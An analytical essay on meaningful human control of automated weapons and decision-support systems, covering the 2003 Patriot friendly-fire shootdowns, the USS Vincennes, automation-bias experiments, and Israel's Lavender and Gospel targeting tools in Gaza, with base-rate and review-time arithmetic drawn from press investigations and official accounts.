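A Patriot battery has a radar, several missile launchers and a control station on a truck, where two soldiers sit at radar screens. A battalion command centre coordinates several batteries. The radar follows each object in the sky as a "track". The software compares the track's flight path and other characteristics with stored criteria for each class of object, such as aircraft, ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. The classification also depends on whether the object answers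 an Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) query. The screen then shows a symbol for the class.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two operating modes for the Patriot system. In semi-automatic mode, the software gives advice and a missile launches only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, the software launches a missile unless an operator stops it, so this mode fits the Defense Department's definition of an autonomous weapon system. Operators can also abort a missile in flight.

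Hawley objected to the automatic mode mainly because it gave operators few points at which to influence an engagement, making it nearly all-or-nothing. One of the contractor's engineers told him that the mode's logic came from Safeguard, a defence against nuclear missiles that the United States briefly deployed in the 1970s. Safeguard was meant to fight at the edge of space in a nuclear war, whereas Patriot worked in lower, busier airspace where mistakes were more likely. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance was not to use the automatic mode. The Army changed its approach after the 1991 Gulf War, in which crews had used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles that moved too fast for people to control each step.

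In 2003, Patriot batteries were assigned to stop ballistic missiles. They had no general role against aircraft, but their crews could fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence.

### The three incidents

The Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait at 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the board of inquiry's findings. As the Tornado began its descent, a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight towards them. They got no reply to an IFF query. The track met all the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the rules of engagement allowed the crew to defend themselves. They launched a missile, which killed the pilot and navigator.

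The board estimated that the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds. The two estimates may start from different moments, but the crew might have had time to call another unit in a minute and would not have in ten seconds. The board also concluded that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, so waiting might have saved the aircraft.

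On 24 March a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of the Iraqi city of Najaf. The pilot fired a radar-seeking missile that disabled the battery but injured nobody, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that the crew had left the battery on automatic while they took cover, and that it had misidentified the F-16 as an enemy. If that is correct, the crew still had a veto in principle, but nobody was at the screens to use it.

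After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted targets checked again before any launch. Units therefore kept their launchers on standby, which let the software stay in automatic mode without being able to fire. The launchers were on standby when two Navy F/A-18s flew back from a mission near Karbala on 2 April. One battery reported a ballistic missile, and the battalion command centre gave the track the same designation. Seconds later another battery, closer to the front, detected the same apparent missile and concluded that it was being targeted. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes the finding by US Central Command, which ran the war, that the matching reports made all three crews "increasingly confident".

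The tactical director at the command centre then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director wanted only to prepare for a possible launch. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so a launcher would fire once it was made ready. The director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. According to Central Command's summary, however, the centre ordered the launch of two missiles. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a television investigation that relied partly on unnamed Army sources, supports Hawley's account that the order set off an automatic launch. The missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of one F/A-18.

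The accounts also differ on what the radars had detected. Central Command said the crews mistook the aircraft for a missile. Hawley says electromagnetic interference with the radar produced a track where there was no object. When the Patriot missile's own seeker found no ballistic missile, the Patriot homed in on the F/A-18 nearby. Riggs reports that none of the battalion's data recorders worked, which would make the question hard to settle.

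The other F/A-18 survived. Riggs's sources say its symbol also changed to that of a ballistic missile on the screens of a battery about 100 miles to the south. That crew had orders to launch, but they were further back and had more time, so the officers checked the flight data first. At the battery that killed White, pressing one tab would have shown whether the object was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the launch came before anyone could press it. The comparison rests on anonymous sources and a single night, but it suggests that a human veto works only if the crew has both the information to question a classification and the time to read it.

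### The failures above the crews

The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely in its power supply. Ground staff had tested the encrypted Mode 4 before the engines started, and the navigator checked the switches in flight, but some power failures produced no warning in the cockpit. The Patriot battery could query Mode 4 but did not have the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted check that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted the missing codes as a contributing factor, although they would not have helped if a power failure had disabled the Tornado's IFF equipment entirely.

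The fault in one aircraft was part of a wider problem. The Defense Science Board (2005) found that Mode 4 "performed very poorly" throughout the war, as it had in many training exercises. The board was puzzled that the deficiency had never received enough support to be fixed permanently. Philip Coyle, a former head of testing at the Defense Department, told Government Executive that tests had shown communications problems with identification since the early 1990s. The department had this feedback but did not act on it.

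The battery that shot down the Tornado was operating "autonomously", by which the British board meant that it had no direct links to its headquarters, not that its weapons fired by themselves. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew spoke to the battalion by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought that a wider view of the airspace would probably have led the crew to recognise the Tornado as friendly despite the missing IFF reply. Coalition planners had also set the return routes without considering where the Patriots were and what they could reach.

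Patriot batteries were often isolated in this way. An Army information paper, *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), lists a major shortage of long-range communications in Patriot brigades. The Defense Science Board found that the links between Patriot, the AWACS and the Navy's ships fell far short of what commanders assumed, and that a battery could be "very much alone".

Training encouraged crews to rely on the one source they had. The British board found that the Army taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They practised recognising generic threats rather than false alarms or the weapons Iraq actually had. According to an Army lessons-learned briefing described by Government Executive, twelve years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened the skills needed to keep track of aircraft. The Army also tended to put inexperienced soldiers in key posts. Its own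 board of inquiry criticised "rote drills" and called Patriot too lethal for crews with such limited training. The crew that shot down the Tornado did what the Army had taught them, unlike the AWACS crew in 1994, whom practical drift had led away from written procedure.

Hawley traces the problem further back, to the people who designed and tested the system. Operational tests before the war had shown that the software sometimes misclassified objects. Developers did not fully correct this in later versions, and crews did not learn of it in training. The developers assumed that operators would compensate for the errors, but nobody tested whether they could. Hawley had warned about relying on automation in a 1992 paper. After the war, a member of the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot.

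There were also more recent warnings. In February 2003 Riggs was with a Patriot battalion in Kuwait when an employee of Raytheon, the manufacturer, burst into the operations centre shouting at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs that they had nearly shot down a Navy F/A-18. A battery in Jordan had also seen false missile tracks before the invasion, but the Army's information paper confirms that Patriot sites in Jordan, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia did not share such reports. White knew some of the danger from the Tornado's loss, and avoiding Patriots was one of his main concerns in his last e-mail home (UPI, 2003).

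### Why most alarms would be false

Patriot crews had to find a few hostile missiles among many friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements of ballistic missiles in 30 days, and described the ratio as 4,000 to 1. When targets are this rare (a low base rate), even a very accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms.

Suppose that the software flags every hostile missile but also flags a small fraction of friendly flights as missiles. If *H* is the number of hostile missiles, *F* the number of friendly flights and *f* the fraction of those flights that the software misclassifies, the share of alarms that are real is:

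*H* / (*H* + *f* × *F*)

The table uses three assumed values of *f*, none of them measured for Patriot. One column counts the nine missiles that Patriots engaged. The other counts every Iraqi launch as if it had triggered an alarm, using the total of 23 from an Army report that *Patriot Hype, Patriot Reality* (2003) discusses.

| Assumed misclassification rate | False alarms in 41,000 flights | Real alarms, 9 missiles | Real alarms, 23 missiles |
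|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 2% | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 18% | 36% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 4 | 69% | 85% |

A system that classified 99.9 percent of friendly flights correctly would therefore still give mostly false alarms. With nine missiles, the error rate would have to be below about 1 in 4,600 friendly flights for most alarms to be real.

The calculation is simplified, since many flights never came near a Patriot and others came within range of several. If each of the roughly 60 batteries had observed every flight, there would have been nearly 2.5 million chances for an error. The calculation also leaves out false tracks that didn't come from any aircraft, of which Riggs reports there were hundreds. If there were even 200, at most about one missile alarm in ten was real, whichever count of missiles is used.

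The shootdowns can look very rare or very frequent, depending on whether they are compared with the number of flights or the number of engagements. Patriots shot down two of about 41,000 friendly flights, or one in 20,500. But American batteries made only 11 engagements in the whole war, so 18 percent of their engagements hit a friendly aircraft.

The crews on 2 April appear to have treated radar reports with a shared cause as independent confirmation. If two radars each gave a false alarm on 1 in 1,000 flights, and their errors were independent, both would be wrong about the same flight only once in a million flights. Over 41,000 flights, a double alarm would then almost always mean a real missile. But if the same interference or software rule misled both radars, the second alarm added little evidence.

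Firing can be justified even when most alarms are false. If 18 percent of alarms are real, there are between four and five false alarms for every real one. Firing every time would then save lives on average if a missile that got through would kill at least five times as many people as a mistaken shot. Intelligence briefings had predicted chemical attacks near Karbala, so a crew could reasonably have thought a missile would be that deadly. A better criticism of firing is that quick further checks, such as checking the object's speed, could have separated many of the false alarms from the real ones.

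The case for firing was weaker when the alarm was for an anti-radiation missile. None of the 11 American engagements involved a real anti-radiation missile. The British board found that the software's criteria covered the many types available worldwide, but should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. The criteria were so broad that a descending Tornado was enough to set off the alarm.

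### The USS Vincennes

Distrusting the automated system would not have prevented an earlier disaster. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a system that links radar, computers and missiles. The crew was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used.

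A Navy investigation under Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared the ship's recorded data with the crew's testimony. The data showed an aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members had told the captain that it was an F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. The investigators concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew to misread correct information. An operator had probably also picked up the signal of a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas and attributed it to the airliner. The captain had less than four minutes between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

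Patriot crews accepted a false classification, while the crew of the Vincennes formed a false belief despite accurate data. Telling crews to trust the machine less would have reduced the first kind of error but perhaps increased the second. Both crews needed an easy way to check a belief against the evidence. On the Vincennes, the large screens did not show altitude, so operators had to read changing numbers on a small display to tell whether the airliner was climbing. Fogarty's report recommended adding altitude to the large screens. *Machine Failing* (2024) attributes both the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns partly to flaws in software procurement and development. Hawley found no mention of the Vincennes in the Army's human-factors assessments of Patriot, even though specialists had widely discussed the incident.

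People also misidentify aircraft when no automatic launch system is involved. Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026, and *Kuwaiti F/A-18 suspected in shootdown of three USAF F-15E jets over Kuwait* (Air Data News) relays reports that a Kuwaiti fighter fired the missiles. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that an American aircraft shot down an American F-16 in the region in December 2026. The investigation into that shootdown is still open.

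Taking authority away from the machine and its crew also created risks. After White's death, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without specific permission from its controllers. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission, so in Hawley's view the order removed Patriot from combat, though by luck no more missiles came.

The Army later added a setting called Weapon Safe, which prevents a launch until an operator consents. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes it as a step back from full automation. The Army also connected battalions to higher headquarters by satellite radio and taught crews to question the software's classifications. These changes gave crews better information and a stronger veto, but crews still shot down friendly aircraft too often in exercises when the Army tested new Patriot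 software a few years after the war. In 2017 Hawley wrote that the Army had not substantially lengthened training and that soldiers still moved on before they became proficient.

### Experiments on automation bias

Hawley believes the Patriot crews showed automation bias, but he reached that conclusion after the event, from documents, interviews and observation of other crews. Experiments can test for the bias more directly, because researchers control when the machine is wrong.

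In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, a task close to that of an air-defence crew. Participants gave an initial answer and could then change it, some after seeing advice attributed to a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. If soldiers behave the same way, a short introductory course could make automation bias worse. But the participants were members of the public answering a survey, and they were in no danger.

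*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, reports a laboratory experiment in which 80 students performed a simulated flying task, some with an automated aid that announced important events and some without. When the aid failed to announce an event, its users responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students who had only the instruments. When the aid recommended a wrong action, users took it in 65 percent of cases, although the instruments showed that it was wrong.

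Colin Holbrook and colleagues report two experiments, with 558 participants in total, in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants briefly saw images of targets, judged whether each was an enemy, and decided whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants changed their minds in most cases, and their accuracy fell. This is weaker evidence of bias than the flying experiment, because participants had only glimpsed the images and had no reason to think the robot's answers were random, so it was reasonable for them to give its opinion some weight.

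Professional training doesn't remove the effect. In 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had all taken a course on using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. For half the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73 percent on average, against 85 percent for the doctors with error-free advice, and the adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. The trial was small. It showed that the flawed advice lowered scores, but it had no group working without AI, so it couldn't show whether the doctors would have done better alone.

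None of these participants was an air-defence officer in combat, where time is shorter and hesitation may be fatal. Similar time pressure is part of the controversy over short reviews of recommended targets in Gaza. The students in the flying experiment also had accurate instruments to consult, whereas the crew that shot down the Tornado had little besides the symbol on the screen, a failed IFF query and a radio relay. Calling the crew's decision automation bias may therefore overstate how much they could have checked.

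### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the nearest operator often takes the blame when an automated system fails. She calls this position the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a collision, whereas an operator who had little control over an automated system may absorb the blame for its failure and so protect the technology. Her cases include the operators at Three Mile Island and the pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected.

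The formal outcomes of the Patriot cases do not fit this pattern well. Central Command found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado, and American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that no one faced charges or discipline. Hawley writes that after the F/A-18 shootdown, an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missiles in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair and showed hindsight bias. Central Command said in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted. The Navy did not punish the crew of the Vincennes either.

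The explanations for the shootdowns are closer to what Elish describes. Riggs reports that the first account to reach one Patriot battery blamed the dead Tornado crew, and that news accounts said the crew had failed to switch on their IFF. The British board rejected that explanation and found that the crew had followed the published speed and height procedures for their return. Central Command's summary of the F/A-18 case described what the Patriot crews mistakenly believed but did not explain what had misled them. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) called the system successful and reported that it had destroyed all nine missiles it engaged.

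Elish's theory is harder to apply to the Vincennes, because Fogarty's investigators had recorded data to support their finding that the crew misread the situation. Blaming the crew was therefore not simply a way to protect Aegis. But Aegis displayed altitude poorly, which made the crew's mistake easier to make, so some of the blame placed on them could belong to its designers.

In the Patriot cases, the people who understood the automatic mode best did not control how crews used it. Hawley knew its weaknesses but had no authority over the batteries, and the tactical director, who did, did not realise what his order would do. The tracing condition of meaningful human control is supposed to rule out this separation. Hawley says the shootdowns had their roots in decisions that developers, testers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier, but the public findings held none of those people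 individually accountable. Dennis White, the F/A-18 pilot's father and a former Air Force pilot, said he did not hold the soldiers responsible. He blamed the Army for not warning coalition pilots that Patriot radars were showing friendly aircraft as enemy missiles.

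## Israel's target-recommendation systems in Gaza

The Patriot crews had little time because they believed a missile was flying towards them. Israeli intelligence officers who reviewed suggested targets in Gaza had no such deadline, yet one said he spent about 20 seconds on each person. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) used two systems to help find targets after Hamas-led militants attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, killing around 1,200 people and taking about 250 hostages. Lavender covered people the IDF suspected of being militants, and the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) covered buildings and other physical sites. Both count as decision support because neither could launch an attack and an officer had to approve each strike.

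The public evidence consists mainly of official statements and three press investigations. David Omand, a former head of the British signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, told The National (2024) that the IDF had not given outsiders independent access to its systems. *‘Lavender’*, by Yuval Abraham, published in April 2024 by the Israeli-Palestinian site +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call, draws on interviews with six intelligence officers. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), published in the New York Times, draws on military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. The Washington Post spoke to more than a dozen people for an investigation in late 2024. Most of the sources stayed anonymous, and Israeli law makes it a crime to describe military technology without permission. Some sources may have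 spoken to more than one outlet, so the reports may not confirm each other independently.

### What the two systems do

Officials have spoken most openly about the Gospel. The IDF (2024) says, in a public account it last revised in October 2026, that the Gospel combines data from separate datasets and suggests physical objects for an analyst to investigate. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in a 2023 interview that analysts had sometimes produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the new system produced 100 a day during an 11-day war in 2021. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, from November 2023, quotes that interview and an IDF announcement that the Gospel used "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace".

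Anonymous officers told The Washington Post that the Gospel drew on hundreds of algorithms, which searched intercepted messages, satellite images and social networks for tunnels, rockets and other targets. One program searched satellite photographs for a fabric that militants used to hide the digging of rocket pits, and did a week's work in 30 minutes. An analyst vetted each suggestion, and a senior officer added those that passed to a "target bank", a list of sites and people ready for attack. +972 Magazine's sources said that the Gospel also recommended strikes on the private homes of suspected militants. According to IEMed (2025), a research institute in Barcelona, a separate system called Fire Factory helped the IDF plan air strikes quickly.

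Lavender is more disputed. The IDF calls it a general-purpose database that organises existing intelligence about members of armed groups. Abraham's sources described something closer to a classifier, which rated almost every one of Gaza's 2.3 million residents from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Developers trained it on data about known members, and it then searched for people with similar characteristics. The Washington Post's sources also described a score, which they said rose if someone shared a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changed phone or address, or appeared in Hamas files.

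Kingsley's sources, however, described Lavender as a database of suspects' phone numbers and home addresses, much as the IDF does. The name may cover both a database and a connected scoring model. The legal commentary *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) notes that the two sides largely agree on what the tools do and differ mostly on how to describe them.

It remains unknown how Lavender weighs its data, what score made someone a target, how often analysts rejected a suggestion, and how many people the IDF attacked because of a score. The IDF has not published any accuracy test.

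### Who reviewed a target

Before the war, analysts had to confirm each entry in the target bank with at least two independent sources and keep it up to date. A senior officer and a military lawyer then validated it. The IDF says that its current rules still require an analyst to identify every target and an authorised intelligence officer to approve it. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, after hearing from other specialists. Tal Mimran, a former IDF legal adviser, similarly told Opinio Juris that lawyers and more senior intelligence officers examined the recommendations in a "target room" and sometimes sent them back.

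At least eight officers told Kingsley that the amount of checking differed from unit to unit. Some units confirmed a person as a militant only after hearing him talk on the phone about his part in Hamas's military wing. In others, according to three officers, being listed in Lavender was enough. The Washington Post reports that vetting took between three minutes and five hours. Its sources said that when the war began, the IDF cut the number of pieces of human intelligence required to support a Lavender prediction from two to one, and that some poorly trained soldiers attacked people with no supporting evidence.

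Abraham's report describes the shortest reviews. About two weeks into the war, his sources said, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked, and judged that it had identified about 90 percent of them correctly. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. A senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said he checked only whether the target was a man, usually by listening to the target's voice. If the target was a woman, officers assumed that the machine had probably made an error, because the groups' military wings have no women.

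Staff then entered the names into tracking software. One program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted an officer when a tracked person's phone suggested that he had come home. The air force could bomb the building after an estimate of how many civilians were inside.

### The arithmetic of 37,000 names

Abraham's sources said Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people at its peak. An error rate of 10 percent would mean about 3,700 people were wrongly marked. If the sample contained 300 people, the true error rate could plausibly be between about 6.6 and 13.4 percent, which would mean roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people were wrongly marked.

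This calculation assumes that the error rate in the sample held for the whole list. It probably did not, because B. said that the list grew and shrank as officers changed the score required. The rate can also be roughly checked against Israel's estimate of Hamas's membership in Gaza, which +972 Magazine gives as about 30,000. If 90 percent of 37,000 people were militants, Lavender had correctly found 33,300. Members of Islamic Jihad could account for the difference, but only if the system had found nearly every militant in the territory. More likely, the error rate was above 10 percent when the list was longest, or the IDF was using a broad definition of a militant.

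The definition matters because the people who checked the sample were testing for "affiliation" with Hamas. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said its training data included civil defence workers and employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry. If the checkers used the same loose definition, they would have counted a civil defence worker as a correct result. The check might also have missed cases in which the suspect was a militant but had given his phone to a relative, which B. said was the most common mistake.

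The figure of 3,700 is not an estimate of deaths, because many people on the list may never have been attacked. Abraham's sources also disagree about how long the mass bombing of junior militants lasted. One officer said it stopped after a week or two, which would be about when the army approved automatic use of the lists. Others said it continued for several weeks.

Checking 37,000 people at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. The table compares this with the range in The Washington Post, whose sources said that about 300 soldiers worked around the clock in the IDF's targeting centre early in the war.

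| Time per person | Total for 37,000 people | Each soldier's share, if 300 divide the work |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | 41 minutes |
| 3 minutes | 1,850 hours | 6 hours |
| 1 hour | 37,000 hours | 123 hours |
| 5 hours | 185,000 hours | 617 hours |

The table assumes one review per person and the same time for each. The 20-second figure comes from B. alone and covers only his check of the target's sex. The 300 soldiers also had other work, including suggestions from the Gospel. Even so, they could have spent an hour reviewing each person in about ten 12-hour days, so a staff shortage does not fully explain the 20-second check. B. said he did dozens of these checks a day, and even fifty would have taken him less than 17 minutes.

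### Decisions made above the reviewer

The most important choices came before any name reached B. According to Kingsley, the IDF's leaders issued an order at 1 p.m. on 7 October that let mid-ranking officers attack the lowest-ranking fighters as well as commanders. Before the war, officers had reserved strikes on family homes for senior militants, partly because such strikes were likely to kill relatives. The order expanded the target list from a few dozen senior militants to tens of thousands of people, too many for analysts to research by hand.

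Commanders also chose the score at which a suspect became a target. "Col. Yoav" ran the data science centre of Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit. In a 2023 lecture on a system for finding "dangerous people", he said that his staff ranked the results and decided on the threshold. Lowering a threshold adds people with lower scores, whose identification is less certain. Suppose, using invented rates, that 5 percent of the 20,000 highest-scoring people are wrongly marked, and that a lower threshold adds 17,000 more, of whom 25 percent are wrongly marked. The number of mistakes rises from 1,000 to 5,250, and the error rate from 5 to about 14 percent. B. described this effect, saying that when officers defined a militant more broadly, the machine began to flag police officers and civil defence workers.

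The threshold fell because commanders wanted more targets. Eleven officers and officials told Kingsley that the air force used up much of the pre-war target bank within days. Five officers said the IDF encouraged many of them to propose a set number of targets each day. B. said superiors shouted at his unit to bring more targets, and that the unit attacked people with lower scores on days when it didn't have enough high-scoring ones. Another officer told Abraham that he had once added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped.

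The demand may have begun with the government. Anadolu Agency's *İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze Şeridi'ndeki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale* (2026) relays a later +972 investigation. According to that investigation, Herzi Halevi, then chief of staff, told the cabinet 48 hours into the war that the IDF had struck 1,500 targets, and the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, asked why it was not 5,000. Halevi answered that these were the approved targets, and Netanyahu said that he did not care about targets and wanted buildings flattened. The IDF later announced that it had struck 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, or about 430 a day. In the 2021 war it had struck about 136 a day.

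Another decision set how many expected civilian deaths an officer could accept. The IDF has four risk levels, which allow zero, up to five, up to ten or up to 20 civilian deaths. Kingsley reports that the highest level became standard on 7 October, whereas in earlier wars officers could rarely go above ten. This broadly supports two of Abraham's sources, who gave limits of 15 and 20 for each junior militant. B. remembered the limit falling to five after a week and then rising again. On 5 November the IDF began requiring special permission to endanger more than ten civilians in strikes on low-ranking militants who posed no immediate threat.

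For comparison, General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander in the American-led war against Islamic State, said that the usual limit on expected civilian deaths had been zero when the target was a low-level commander. An attack expected to kill 15 civilians needed permission from the head of US Central Command.

The casualty limit can matter more than the system's accuracy. One of Abraham's sources gave the example of a militant at home with ten civilians. Suppose the air force bombs ten such homes and kills everyone inside, but one of the ten targets is not a militant. The strikes kill nine militants and 101 civilians. A perfect classifier would have excluded the misidentified man, preventing 11 of the civilian deaths, but the other nine strikes would still have killed 90 civilians. A limit of five civilian deaths per strike would have stopped all ten strikes, as long as officers knew how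 many people were at home.

Officers often did not know how many civilians a strike would endanger. Kingsley's sources said that the IDF divided Gaza into 620 sectors and used phone signals to estimate what share of residents had left each one. Officers then assumed that each building had emptied at the same rate as its sector. On 16 November 2023 the IDF bombed a house in a largely empty neighbourhood while trying to destroy a tunnel. Sixteen members of the Malaka family had lived there before the war. If 80 percent of the neighbours had gone, the formula would have predicted about three people in the house. Two survivors said that 52 people were sheltering there and that at least 42 of them died. A limit of 20 civilians per strike offers little protection when the estimate is this inaccurate.

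The decision to attack people at home made the error worse. Abraham's sources said the IDF chose homes because its surveillance could easily link a person to an address. Three of them said the IDF used unguided bombs on junior targets to save expensive weapons, so a strike usually destroyed the whole building. Hours could pass between the alert and the strike. Kingsley describes a case in which officers had last checked on a money changer seven hours before the strike. He had already left, and the bomb killed two women.

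### How an approval can lose its content

An officer may still be able to refuse a target after the process has removed any reason to do so. Before the war, an officer preparing a strike on a militant had to establish that the militant held a senior post, where he lived and when he was at home. In the process that Abraham's sources describe, the order of 7 October made rank irrelevant, the score replaced evidence of membership, tracking software supplied the location and a formula supplied the number of civilians. The officer only had to check for a male voice. A civilian man would pass that check as easily as a militant, so the approval did not depend on whether the target was a militant or a civilian, which was the fact that mattered most in law.

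In effect, the army approved Lavender's targets once, when it accepted the result of the sample. One source said officers afterwards treated mistakes "statistically", so a doubtful case could go ahead because the list as a whole was accurate enough. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research organisation, suggests that automation bias, pressure for numbers and fatigue probably combined to make reviews short. Automation bias explains less in B.'s case, because he described the short check as the protocol, and a more sceptical officer would have had to go beyond it to do more.

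Some officers defended this arrangement. One argued that in wartime it was not worth an analyst's time to investigate every junior militant. B. said he trusted a statistical process more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. His point has weight, because angry people also misjudge evidence and many of the officers had lost someone on 7 October. But nobody has reported testing whether human analysts made more mistakes than Lavender, and a statistical process stays reliable only if someone keeps measuring its errors.

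The IDF had largely stopped measuring the results of its strikes. In earlier wars, intelligence staff checked after a strike whether the target had died and how many civilians had died with him. Abraham's sources said that the army dropped these checks for junior militants to save time. According to 11 officers who spoke to Kingsley, the military rarely tried to count dead civilians in its reviews, so officers could hardly tell whether the formula for estimating civilian deaths worked. Without this feedback, the 90 percent figure remained in use even as the threshold changed.

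Commanders had the authority to refuse a target but lacked information about the intelligence behind it. Former officials told The Washington Post that senior commanders could not tell from intelligence reports whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source. An analyst could click through to the underlying data, but one former official doubted that even the people who wrote the reports knew which findings came from an algorithm. An internal audit had also found that some of the language software misinterpreted Arabic slang. Commanders who did not know which findings depended on that software could not treat them with extra caution.

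### The Israeli military's reply

The IDF rejects most of this account. UPI reported that Nadav Shoshani, an IDF spokesman, defended Lavender in April 2024 as a tool for collecting and analysing information. The IDF told the Guardian that month that Lavender was "not a system, but simply a database" and was not a list of people confirmed as targets. In its later public account, the IDF says that a suggestion from either tool can never be the only basis for a target and that analysts must examine the evidence independently. It also says that commanders assess the expected civilian harm of each strike separately, and that the tools reduce mistakes by giving analysts better information.

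Parts of the reply fit the evidence. All three investigations describe people approving strikes, and some units checked carefully. Officers told Kingsley that they had sometimes hacked a target's phone to hear who was with him, or spent more than an hour tracing the phones of a building's other residents. The description of Lavender as a database also fits what many of Kingsley's sources said. Wood and colleagues distinguish AI that processes intelligence from AI that recommends targets, and Lavender could have been used to process intelligence in one unit and to recommend targets in another.

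In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF said that it has no AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". This denial is harder to accept, because a year earlier Col. Yoav had told an audience about a system that ranked people by their likeness to known militants. He said that the IDF had used it to find Hamas missile squad commanders in 2021. The IDF could reply that a ranking only directs an analyst's attention, but that would concede that the system made predictions and dispute only how officers used them.

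Most of the IDF's reply describes what its procedures require, so it and the anonymous officers' accounts of what they did can both be true. In response to Kingsley's findings, the IDF denied that accepting a Lavender listing as proof was policy and said that superiors would have overruled an analyst who did so. It did not say how often this had happened. This gap between rules and practice resembles the practical drift that Snook found in Iraq, but it opened within weeks, and the most consequential changes were orders from above. Officers who used the new casualty limits were therefore following the rules.

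The evidence on the limits goes beyond conflicting testimony. Kingsley and his colleagues confirmed the orders with officers who knew their contents, and the IDF acknowledged that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October. The IDF can still say that a limit of 20 was only a ceiling, below which a commander had to judge each strike. Officer A., one of Abraham's sources, said that in practice this judgement had disappeared and the limit worked as permission. Strike files showing how often commanders refused attacks under the limit would help settle the matter, but the IDF has not released them.

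### Legal assessments and later disclosures

The laws of war require an attacker to distinguish fighters from civilians, take feasible precautions and refrain from an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. They do not forbid decision-support software. The treaties do not mention AI or set an acceptable error rate or ratio of civilian to fighter casualties. Lawyers therefore disagree about how much the software itself matters.

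Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four Israeli tools, including Lavender, the Gospel and Where's Daddy?, and warned that their reliance on faulty data could lead soldiers to attack civilians. Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak go further in the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), which discusses an analysis that found that Lavender violates the laws of war. Omand, by contrast, told The National in 2024 that if things were going wrong, the fault lay in the rules people had set, not in malfunctioning machines.

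The evidence on casualty limits and home strikes mostly supports Omand, since those decisions would have killed many civilians even if the target list had contained no errors. But he separates bad rules from bad machines too sharply. People set the threshold, which affected how often the machine was wrong, and a proper review might have caught the technical errors over phones and slang.

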